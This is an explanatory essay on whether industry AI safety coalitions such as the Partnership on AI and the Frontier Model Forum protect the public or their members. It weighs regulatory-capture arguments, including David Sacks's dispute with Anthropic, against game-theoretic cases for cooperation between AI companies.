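# Do industry AI safety coalitions protect the public or their members?

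## What industry AI coalitions are and what the question asks

An industry AI coalition is a joint body or pledge of AI companies with a stated safety purpose. The members, mostly competitors, use these coalitions to compare safety practices, pay for research, write technical standards, or promise governments and the public that they will take certain precautions. The Partnership on AI, founded in 2016, brought together most of the large American technology companies of the time. The Frontier Model Forum followed in 2023 with a much smaller membership of companies that build frontier models, which are AI models among the most capable yet built. By late 2026 developers had signed several further pledges and were planning at least one new body.

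People disagree about whom these coalitions serve. Defenders argue that a company that spends time and money on safety by itself will fall behind one that doesn't, so companies have to take precautions together. They worry about free riders, companies that benefit from others' restraint, or from a group's reputation, without doing their share. A developer free rides if it skips expensive safety tests while its competitors' tests keep customers confident in AI. Critics suspect that large companies use joint bodies to keep out smaller rivals, delay binding law, or agree to compete less hard with each other. One of their worries is regulatory capture, in which policy favours the regulated industry over the public. A common example is the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which between 1938 and 1978 licensed no new airline of the kind that flew the main long-distance routes.

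### What the existing coalitions can do

The Partnership on AI holds discussions and publishes material. Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced it on 28 September 2016. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, DeepMind co-founder Suleyman (2016) described it as a forum for open discussion that would also formulate best practices. According to the announcement, as quoted in Fortune (2016), the group "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies."

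The Partnership is legally a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from non-profit organisations and companies, according to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* page. After Apple joined, the early board had six company seats and six non-profit ones. Directors approve the overall research plan but not the conclusions of individual projects, so a founding company cannot use its seat to dictate a finding. Nor can a company tie its main contribution to a favoured project. These are real protections, but funders can still leave, and the Partnership on AI's *Annual report 2025* (2026) attributes 53% of revenue to companies and 47% to philanthropy.

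The Partnership on AI has a broad membership. Its *Annual report 24* (2025) counts 128 partners in 16 countries in 2024, and the newer list of partners includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as well as the American Civil Liberties Union, the BBC and UNICEF. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, is not on it. The partners mostly produce guidance. For example, eighteen organisations that support the Partnership's framework for synthetic media (AI-made images, audio and video) have written case studies for it.

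The Frontier Model Forum is a different sort of organisation, although it also works mainly by discussing and publishing. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it on 26 July 2023. Their joint statement, published on Google's site as *Frontier Model Forum*, set out four aims: safety research, best practices, sharing knowledge with governments and others, and supporting useful applications such as cancer detection. The Forum no longer lists the last of these among its core tasks. Amazon and Meta joined later, bringing the membership to six. The Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), named the same six members in *The AI Security Landscape*, his June 2026 testimony to a US House subcommittee.

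The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the tax category for business leagues such as chambers of commerce and trade associations. Unlike a charity, which has to serve the public and faces tight limits on lobbying, a business league exists to advance its members' common interests and may lobby freely. However, the Frontier Model Forum undertakes on its *Our mission* page to provide public benefits and not to lobby. How much this rules out depends on how lobbying is defined. Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count. By that standard, some of Meserole's testimony would qualify. He declined to advocate specific measures but urged policymakers to build on existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones.

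Members' fees fund the Frontier Model Forum, which had revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year, and members' representatives make up its board. Judging by the titles in its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), four of the six directors (those from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) work in policy or public affairs. This may only reflect whom companies usually send to a trade association, but it does mean that most of the directors do not run safety tests for a living. The founders also promised an advisory board of people with diverse backgrounds, but the Forum's current governance summary mentions only the executive director and the board of members.

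Who may join depends on what counts as a frontier model, and the Forum has changed its definition. The founders defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, which, read literally, would cover almost nothing. Under the present wording, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A developer can therefore trail the leader by up to about a year and still qualify. The Forum says it widened the definition intentionally, to include more companies that could contribute.

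A company needs more than capability to join the Frontier Model Forum. The criteria on the Forum's *Membership* page require an applicant to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to society, publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and support outside research. It must also show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years. These entry conditions are demanding on paper, but the published criteria contain no penalty for a member that later stops meeting them.

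Other coalitions write standards, which are agreed specifications or tests that let separate organisations do or measure the same thing in the same way. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and others set up in 2021, has written a standard for attaching a signed record of origin to a photograph or video. MLCommons, launched in 2020, publishes shared tests of AI systems, at first for speed and later also for harmful answers. The Coalition for Secure AI, formed in 2024 under the standards organisation OASIS, works on security practices. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) launched in December 2025 and reported 305 members less than a year later. It is a borderline case under the definition because it mainly aims to make AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) work with one another, and security is one of several concerns.

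Outside organizations can enforce a standard they didn't write. A large customer may refuse products that don't meet it, or a legislature may write it into law. Discussion papers are rarely enforced this way because they seldom contain a pass-or-fail test.

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with more than fifty other organisations. It promotes open AI development, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. It presents openness as good for safety as well as innovation. Openness is also a commercial strategy for some members, as keeping models closed is for some of their competitors.

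The remaining kind of coalition is the joint pledge, which needs no staff, budget or board. On 9 November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and six other AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. They promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but agreed no shared limits on risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Google and Meta did not sign. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text had no means of enforcement, and that the French presidency's communiqué set out neither a timetable nor sanctions. It counted seven signatory companies instead of ten.

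An industry AI coalition may be a charity, a business league or only a pledge. These forms differ a good deal in who funds and governs them, but much less in what they can do to a member that misbehaves.

| | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2016 | 2023 | 2026 |
| Members | 128 partners in 2024: companies, charities, universities, media | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Ten companies and six countries |
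| Legal form | Charity, 501(c)(3) | Business league, 501(c)(6) | Signed declaration |
| Funder | Companies 53%, philanthropy 47% | Member companies' fees | No common fund announced |
| Stated purpose | AI that benefits people and society | Safety and security of frontier AI | Independent testing, incident warnings, developer responsibility |
| Power to penalise a member | None in its published governance terms | None in its published membership criteria | None announced |

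All three are forms of self-regulation, or at least steps towards it. Self-regulation means rules that companies in an industry set for themselves, with or without penalties. In July 2023, seven AI companies agreed voluntary safety commitments with the White House. This was self-regulation, though largely at the government's request. A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its industry, sometimes under a public regulator. FINRA, which oversees American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, can fine a firm or expel it from the business.

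None of the coalitions in the table has such powers. Two newer efforts may come closer. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The companies that signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with the Trump administration, have pledged to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to a White House announcement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

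How much the lack of penalties matters depends on what a coalition asks its members to do. Two companies that warn each other about a new way of tricking their models both gain from the exchange, so neither needs the threat of a fine to continue. But when companies promise to hold back a profitable product, each has a reason to break the promise even though it wants the others to keep it.

### Motive, effect and the alternative

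The dispute over these coalitions mixes three questions: why companies join, what the coalitions change, and what would have happened without them. People often treat an answer to one as if it settled the others. For example, evidence that a company joined the Forum to improve its image does not establish whether the Forum made any model safer.

Suppose two developers sign a joint pledge to test each new model, before release, for how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. Company A signs because its sales team wants a safety badge to show customers. It had no such tests, so it has to build them, and it finds that one of its models is dangerous. Company B signs because its founders are frightened of the risk, but it has run the same tests for years, so the pledge changes nothing it does. The pledge protected the public only through Company A, which signed for commercial reasons.

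Fagan took roughly this view when the Forum began. He told Confino that he starts by assuming that nobody who walks into a policymaker's office is an altruist, and that companies are there for their shareholders. He still expected lawmakers to use the Forum, though cautiously, because the companies know how their systems work and regulators "will always be behind." In his account, the two sides need each other because the companies have the knowledge and research money, while the regulator can put a rule in place. He held policymakers responsible for preventing undue influence. That seems right as a matter of duty, but it is harder in practice, since a policymaker who relies on companies for technical knowledge may also need that knowledge to notice when they are distorting the facts.

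In *From Principles to Rules*, a chapter on how governments should regulate frontier AI, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) also distrust companies' motives but respect their expertise. They assume that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices but that their incentives do not match the public interest. From these assumptions, which do not depend on whether a particular chief executive is sincere, they conclude that governments should begin by requiring companies to follow broad principles, have regulators and outside parties closely monitor how companies comply, and build up their own expertise in the meantime.

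Evidence about motive still helps to predict how a coalition will behave under pressure, though it cannot show what the coalition has achieved so far. Company A may drop its tests once they cost more than the badge is worth, while Company B has a reason to continue them even when nobody is checking.

A coalition's guideline has an effect only if it leads a company to do something it wouldn't otherwise have done, such as test a model more thoroughly, delay a release or repair a flaw. Outsiders can't easily observe these changes. Annual reports tend to list what is easy to count, such as publications, grants and meetings, which are only means by which a coalition might change what companies do. The same act can also protect both the public and members, as when one company's warning helps the others avoid an accident that would embarrass them and harm the public. The two groups' interests diverge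 when a precaution costs members money and benefits only outsiders, or when a rule hurts competitors more than it reduces risk.

The alternative is the hardest of the three to establish, and much of the disagreement is about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten companies build frontier models. Four would test their models properly with no coalition and no law, six with a coalition, and nine under a law. The coalition then results in two more careful companies than doing nothing would, but three fewer than the law would.

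Now suppose that legislators drop a bill because the coalition exists, and that the bill would otherwise have passed with probability *p*. Without the coalition, the expected number of careful companies is 4(1 − *p*) + 9*p*, or 4 + 5*p*. With the coalition there are six, which is more only if *p* is below 0.4. If the coalition doesn't change the bill's chances, this objection doesn't apply, whatever *p* is. So someone who thinks that strict legislation was close and that voluntary promises stopped it will judge a coalition harshly, while someone who thinks legislation was never likely will praise it for the same record. Even without a coalition or a law, companies might have taken the same precautions separately, or a public agency might have brought them together.

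On 21 July 2023, five days before announcing the Forum, its four founders joined Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection in making voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Without the Forum, the companies would have had to find or build something similar, or break that commitment. Some of the credit for whatever the Forum has achieved may therefore belong to the officials who asked for it.

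## The sceptical case: shutting out rivals or heading off regulation

Sceptics make two arguments about industry AI coalitions and often merge them, calling both "regulatory capture". The first is that large AI companies want rules because they can afford to follow them and smaller competitors cannot. The second is that the companies want to avoid rules, and make voluntary promises so that lawmakers will see no need for a stricter law. But lobbying for a licensing law is the opposite of lobbying against one, so each argument needs its own evidence.

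### How rules can shut out competitors

The economist George Stigler set out the theory behind the exclusion argument in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He treated regulation as something an industry can acquire from politicians, who want votes and money in return. An industry may want subsidies or fixed prices, or it may want the state to keep out new companies or restrict a substitute, as butter producers want for margarine. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which admitted no new trunk airlines.

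On this theory, ordinary people rarely stop such rules, because each person loses too little to notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs 100 million households $1 a year each and earns five companies an extra $20 million a year each. Few households will study the bill, but each company will pay someone to lobby for it. A coalition could make lobbying easier, because its members already meet and have written technical guidance that a legislature might copy into law.

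Stigler's own evidence was suggestive at best. He found, for instance, that in the early 1930s American states tended to allow heavier trucks if more of their farms owned trucks, and if their railways carried freight over longer distances and so competed less with trucks. This fits the theory, but a correlation across states in one industry is weak evidence for a claim about regulation in general.

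A company can also gain from a rule that raises its own costs, as Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). This can happen when the market price rises by more than the company's costs do. In a hypothetical example, a new rule adds $1 to a large company's cost of making each unit and $3 to its smaller competitors' cost. The competitors raise their prices, and the market price goes up by $2. The large company now earns $1 more on every unit it sells and comes out ahead unless it loses many sales. It can gain even if none of its competitors goes out of business.

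Many safety rules cost small companies almost as much as large ones. A developer with ten customers has to write a safety framework and hire an auditor, just as a developer with ten million does. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that complying with an AI safety law costs $20 million a year. This is 0.03% of revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion. For a company that takes in $500 million it is 4%, which might be most of its profit, and for one that takes in $50 million it is 40%, which would probably close it. The Townhall opinion piece *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) complains that outside audits are fixed costs that a large company can absorb easily and a start-up cannot.

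Few companies can afford to train a frontier model even where no safety law exists. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, found that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Training a model costs a great deal, but serving one more customer costs very little. They expected intense competition behind the frontier. A compliance bill of $20 million would hardly deter a company about to spend billions on training, but it could seriously harm smaller companies behind the frontier or those that adapt other people's models.

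Vipra and Korinek warned that concentration could lead to more regulatory capture, and said regulators should watch for strategic lobbying. They also saw a possible benefit, since companies under less competitive pressure may release products less hastily and invest more in safety research. The exclusion argument therefore depends heavily on how far a rule extends to smaller companies.

### David Sacks's charge against Anthropic

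The best-known version of the exclusion argument in AI comes from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the Trump administration's "AI czar" and later became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

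Sacks has repeated the charge often since then. In July 2026 he said that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" from open-weight models, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). In August he attacked a proposal for a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, arguing that the word "self" disguised a new government agency that would test and approve models. He called it a "DMV for AI," after the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Fortune (2026) countered in a headline that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but it doesn't answer the exclusion argument, because an industry may thrive under regulation precisely because new firms can't enter it.

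In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead without asking the government for anything. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces at length, he accused them of wanting evaluators to "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier." The following month, a draft leaked of a federal safety bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. Sacks said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

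Amodei published five principles for AI legislation on 30 November, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Sacks replied by asking whether Amodei knew what his own lobbyists had been pushing for, and wrote that "the regulatory capture could not be more obvious."

Sacks wrote that Anthropic was lobbying to regulate models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or individual calculations. A South Korean commentary that quotes his post, OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, puts current frontier models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. The research group Epoch AI has estimated about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The threshold would therefore cover models well behind the frontier. Sacks added that a start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model of this size, training it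 a little further for a particular job, "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime."

His last point is an inference about how the law would work, as "presumably" indicates, and lawmakers can avoid that result. The European Union's AI Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. But under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Since European legislators also chose 10²⁵, proposing that number doesn't prove an intention to exclude anyone. However, it was much closer to the frontier when they chose it, and anyone who proposes it in late 2026 ought to explain why a safety law needs a threshold so far below the most capable models.

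Anthropic's main defence, according to Freedom Bunker, is that the laws it has supported exempt smaller developers. When Sacks first accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, its co-founder Jack Clark called the accusation "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later, Amodei wrote a blog post about how much the company and the administration agreed on (Axios, *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*, 2025). Anthropic also sells its models to many start-ups, so it would lose business if start-ups in general did badly. That gives it a reason to protect companies that build on its models, but not ones that compete with them.

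Sacks has interests of his own, because venture capitalists make money from start-ups. That doesn't refute his argument, just as Anthropic's interests don't refute its warnings. He has also been less certain about motive than his sharper phrases suggest. In March 2026, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), he said that Anthropic might have acted for ideological reasons rather than to shut out competitors. Sincere people can still write a rule that keeps start-ups out. But Sacks's evidence concerns one company's draft bill and its chief executive's essays, and does not show that the Frontier Model Forum, or any other coalition, asked for a threshold of 10²⁵.

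Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks's alternative is product liability, under which the maker of a product pays for the damage it does. Townhall argues that liability grows with that damage, so unlike a fixed audit fee, it doesn't fall hardest on small companies. This is an advantage, but a company cannot pay out more than it has. If a start-up worth $50 million causes $10 billion of damage, its victims bear nearly all of the loss, and the start-up has too little reason to guard against accidents on that scale. Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

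### The narrowing lead over open-weight models

Max von Thun, European director of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, thinks sincerity and self-interest can both explain AI companies' positions on safety. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he describes many of the views about AI safety as "very genuinely held." But he also points out that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats," or lasting advantages over competitors, while they are spending huge sums and seeking investment. Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, similarly thinks the companies have real safety concerns and some commercial anxiety. She finds the timing of their calls to slow down "very suspicious."

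Much of the commercial pressure comes from open-weight models, which cost customers less to use. A September 2026 Mozilla report, cited by Tom's Hardware, estimated that open-weight models trailed the leading closed American models by just over four months. Amodei has estimated that American frontier developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The comparisons differ because not every open-weight model is Chinese, but both leads are short.

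A short lead is a problem for a company that has to recover its training costs. In an invented example, a closed model costs $2 billion to train and earns $400 million a month above its running costs until a free model matches it. The company loses money if its lead lasts four months, because it earns only $1.6 billion, but makes a profit if the lead lasts six months and it earns $2.4 billion. A rule that delayed open-weight models by two months would be worth $800 million to this company.

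A closed developer that wants to extend its lead over open-weight models has a strong motive to support a rule only if the rule holds those models back more than its own. A rule that delayed everyone equally would leave the lead roughly unchanged. A rule that slowed only the most advanced developers would shorten it, unless the developers behind them also slowed down because they had nothing new to copy. This motive therefore poorly explains why a company would ask for limits on frontier developers alone. It better explains support for a low compute threshold, or the warnings about Chinese open-weight models that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly gave American policymakers in July 2026.

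Those warnings also have a basis in safety. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, other people can remove the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and the developer can't take the model back. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that the harm such altered models could do outweighs the case for them. A rule on open-weight models might therefore protect both the public and a closed developer's profits, so evidence that the developer profits would not show whether the rule was a good one.

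Von Thun and Sacks have similar suspicions but draw opposite conclusions. Sacks wants fewer rules, while Von Thun objects to letting companies form what he calls a "safety cartel" and wants public authorities to write the rules. He points to the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of models it classes as posing systemic risk to carry out evaluations, take security measures and report incidents.

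### Exemptions, thresholds and customers

Some laws that AI companies have supported do not fit the exclusion argument well. California's SB 53 was enacted in 2025 with Anthropic's support, and its main duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Under such a law, the invented companies with revenues of $50 million and $500 million would pay nothing and only the one with $65 billion would pay the $20 million, which would give smaller competitors a slight advantage.

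Illinois legislators went further in 2026 with SB 315, which also requires outside audits but, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, still applies only to the very largest developers. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, while a network belonging to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. The endorsements are hard to explain as an attempt to load costs onto start-ups, because the two companies were accepting a cost that their small competitors wouldn't share. Transformer infers that the companies didn't expect compliance to be onerous.

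Start-ups and their investors may still have reasons to worry about a law that exempts them. A growing company eventually reaches the threshold, and with the invented figures, going from $500 million to $501 million in revenue would cost it $20 million. A legislature could soften that jump by phasing in the duties, but it couldn't remove the cost altogether. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that even rules aimed only at frontier developers would let the incumbents write the terms and then keep others out.

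A regulator might also move the threshold later. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in Congress in 2026, applies its full licensing scheme only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #179 Part 2* that the first analysis he saw conceded the bill wouldn't kill open-source AI, but condemned it because the regulator could change the thresholds. He was impatient with this objection, since no law could deal with catastrophic risks and also promise never to restrict an open model. He has a point, but a company deciding whether to invest for ten years has some reason to ask who can change the threshold, and by how much.

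Customers could undo an exemption without any change in the law, as has happened with data security. No general American law requires a software start-up to have a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant assesses its security controls, but many large companies won't buy from a supplier without one. If hospitals and banks came to expect the audits that frontier developers must undergo, the company with $50 million in revenue would have to pay the $20 million after all or lose those customers. Buyers may accept a cheaper certificate for a less capable model, though, and they may have good reasons to ask for one.

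A coalition's standard could have the same effect where there is no law. No legislature would have had a chance to write in an exemption, and the companies that wrote the standard would probably find it cheapest to meet. Setting a standard is a more plausible way for a coalition to raise rivals' costs than lobbying, at least for coalitions that have promised not to lobby.

### How voluntary promises can head off a law

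The argument that coalitions head off regulation assumes that companies would rather have no law. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled such companies in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), a paper about pollution. In the model, companies first decide how far to cut pollution voluntarily. The people harmed by the pollution then decide whether to organise a political campaign, which would lead to a binding standard. The companies therefore have a reason to cut pollution just enough that a campaign isn't worth its cost.

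Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law would cut harm by 100 units and that campaigners would have to spend the equivalent of 30 units to win it. If the companies do nothing, the campaigners gain 100 − 30 = 70 by fighting, so they fight. If the companies adopt a voluntary standard that cuts harm by 70, the law would add only 30, which is what it would cost to win. The campaigners would then gain nothing by fighting, and the companies would have to cut harm by only 70 instead of 100.

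The more a campaign for a law would cost the campaigners, the less the companies need to offer to prevent it. If it would cost 60, a standard that cuts harm by 40 is enough. If it would cost more than 100, the companies needn't offer anything, because nobody would campaign. If it would cost only 5, they would have to cut harm by 95, and they may prefer to wait for the law.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett viewed self-regulation more favourably than people who argue that companies use it to head off regulation usually do. They showed that under certain conditions everyone gains, because campaigners do at least as well as they would have by fighting, and both sides save the cost of the fight. They also found that releases of toxic chemicals had fallen faster in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups, as one would expect if companies cut pollution to avoid regulation.

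But the public can also end up worse off. The table below shows variations on the example, and its last column gives what the public would gain if the companies offered nothing and the campaigners fought.

| Case | Smallest promise that stops the campaign | What the public gets from the promise | What it would get from a campaign, less the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The campaign is certain to succeed | 70 | 70 | 70 |
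| The campaign has an even chance | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| It is certain to succeed, but campaigners receive only 40% of the benefit | 25 | 25 | 70 |
| It is certain to succeed, but companies deliver only 20 of the 70 they promised, and nobody notices | 70 | 20 | 70 |

When a campaign for a law might fail, the public does better with a certain cut in harm of 40 than with a gamble on the law worth 20. When most of a law's beneficiaries free ride on a few campaigners, companies only have to satisfy those few. A promise to cut harm by 25 then stops a law that would have been worth much more to everyone else. If nobody can tell whether companies are keeping their promise, they can stop the campaign without making the cut.

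The two bad cases seem more likely for AI than for pollution. A catastrophic AI accident would put almost everyone at risk, but few people campaign about it. A 1986 federal law made factories report how much they released of toxic chemicals, so outsiders could see whether the amounts were falling. Nobody publishes comparable figures for how carefully AI companies test their models. Laws that require companies to disclose their safety practices may therefore make voluntary promises more valuable, by making it easier to catch a company that breaks one.

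### Who makes the heading-off argument about AI

David Karpf, a political scientist, argued after Amodei's September essay that we cannot rely on the AI industry to rein in its own excesses. Amodei had compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. In the model's terms, he doubts that the companies will deliver the 70 they promise.

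Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, make a similar point about proposals for an AI version of FINRA. They argue that FINRA works as well as it does because it enforces laws passed by Congress under the supervision of a public agency. They quote the former Treasury official Graham Steele, who accepts self-regulation as a small part of a wider framework but not as a substitute for one. These critics all object to lawmakers treating voluntary precautions as enough, not to the precautions themselves.

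A company can also head off a strict law with a weak one, and critics accuse Anthropic of attempting this with its leaked draft bill. The draft would have made federal law override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, it would have let a court block a model only if the model posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft not clearly better than no law, given how much state law it would have displaced.

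Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company has said since 2024 that Congress should override state law on AI safety only if it passes a very strong federal standard. He promised to revise the draft to give states a larger role, as quoted by Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Amodei went further in his November essay, writing that federal law should mainly set a floor that states can exceed, and that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," according to Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Karpf had argued much the same against him two months earlier. The draft and the essay would have quite different effects on state law, so it matters which the company's lobbyists follow.

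Sacks attacked the same draft for covering too many companies, while these critics attacked it for requiring too little of them. Both complaints could be correct, since a bill can cover hundreds of companies and require little of each. But the second complaint, if correct, weakens the case that the bill's purpose is to drive out small competitors, because the less a law requires, the less they have to spend to comply.

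### Opposite predictions

If the exclusion argument is right, we would expect coalition members to seek binding rules, especially ones that reach smaller companies. They would ask for low thresholds, government approval before release, or limits on open-weight models, and oppose exemptions for small developers. If the heading-off argument is right, we would expect members to resist binding rules. They would announce new pledges when a strict bill looks likely to pass and lose interest in them once the bill is no longer a threat. Where they can't stop a law, they would ask for a weak federal one that overrides stronger state laws.

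Members of the same coalition may disagree about regulation. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta all belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the AI version of FINRA in 2026, and the chief executives of OpenAI and Microsoft praised it, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. The exclusion argument can explain this split, because Meta publishes open-weight models and might expect a regulator to restrict them, but an honest disagreement about how dangerous the technology is can also explain it.

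Neither argument predicts that a company would ask for strict, binding rules that apply to itself, exempt its small competitors and leave states free to go further.

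## The case that coalitions reduce risk

Defenders of coalitions can argue that a company would ask for strict rules on itself because a rule that binds everyone would let it be careful without falling behind its competitors. A joint promise would do the same if every company kept it.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out this argument at length. In most industries, customers avoid dangerous products, courts make companies pay for the damage they cause, and regulators set minimum standards. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all had ties to OpenAI, doubted that these pressures would be enough for AI. Customers can't easily tell how safe a model is, an accident may hurt people who aren't customers, and regulators know less about the technology than developers do. Each company then largely decides for itself how careful to be,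 and being careful takes time and money.

### Why both companies rush

Game theorists call this kind of problem a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each choose whether to be careful or to rush. The payoffs below are invented and include everything the companies care about, such as profits and the accidents they expect to suffer.

| | Company B is careful | Company B rushes |
|---|---|---|
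| Company A is careful | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 2, B gets 8 |
| Company A rushes | A gets 8, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Company A does better by rushing, whatever it expects B to do. If B is careful, A gets 8 by rushing and 6 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 3 by rushing and 2 by being careful. The same is true for B, so both companies rush and get 3 each, even though neither has misjudged the danger and both would have got 6 by being careful.

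If rushing is certain to bring a penalty above 2, being careful is the better choice whatever the other company does. With a penalty of 2.5, rushing against a careful competitor yields 5.5 instead of 8, which is less than the 6 from being careful. Rushing against a competitor that also rushes yields 0.5, which is less than the 2 from being careful.

A penalty of 1.5 is too small because a company would still get 6.5 by rushing against a careful competitor. One company would therefore rush while the other held back. The penalty also has to be close to certain. If an inspector catches only one rushing company in four, the penalty has to be above 8 to have the same average effect.

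Askell, Brundage and Hadfield listed five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate. Four of them change the numbers in the table: companies gain more when everyone is careful (the 6), lose less when they are careful alone (the 2), gain less by rushing alone (the 8), or suffer more when everyone rushes (the 3). The fifth is trust that the other company will be careful.

With the payoffs in the table, trust doesn't make A more careful. A gains more by rushing if it trusts B to be careful (2 extra) than if it doesn't (1 extra). But suppose customers dislike reckless companies enough to reduce the 8 to 5. Each company then does best by copying the other, and will be careful if it thinks the other is more likely than not to be careful. A coalition that only holds meetings could then build enough trust for both companies to switch from rushing to being careful. Askell, Brundage and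 Hadfield thought AI companies might sometimes be in this position without realising it, because the companies overestimate how much their interests conflict, and recommended correcting such mistakes.

Companies also compete for years, so each can respond to what the other did last time. Suppose both start out careful, but if either rushes, both rush from then on. A company that rushes then gains 2 once and loses 3 in every later round. This isn't worth it for a company that values each round at least 40% as much as the round before. A coalition can therefore do without a formal penalty if its members notice rushing quickly and care enough about the future. The arrangement fails if one company believes its next model will put it permanently ahead, because it then has no later rounds to worry about.

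The table leaves out the public. It would look the same if "careful" meant keeping prices high and "rushing" meant cutting them, and in that case customers would be better off if the companies failed to cooperate. So the game shows why AI companies might need a coalition to be careful, but not that their agreement would be good for anyone else.

### One company's accident

A company may also suffer for what a competitor does, because outsiders often can't tell them apart. In 2002 the management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called this a "reputation commons problem". The companies in an industry share a reputation, much as farmers might share a pasture, and each has too little reason to protect it.

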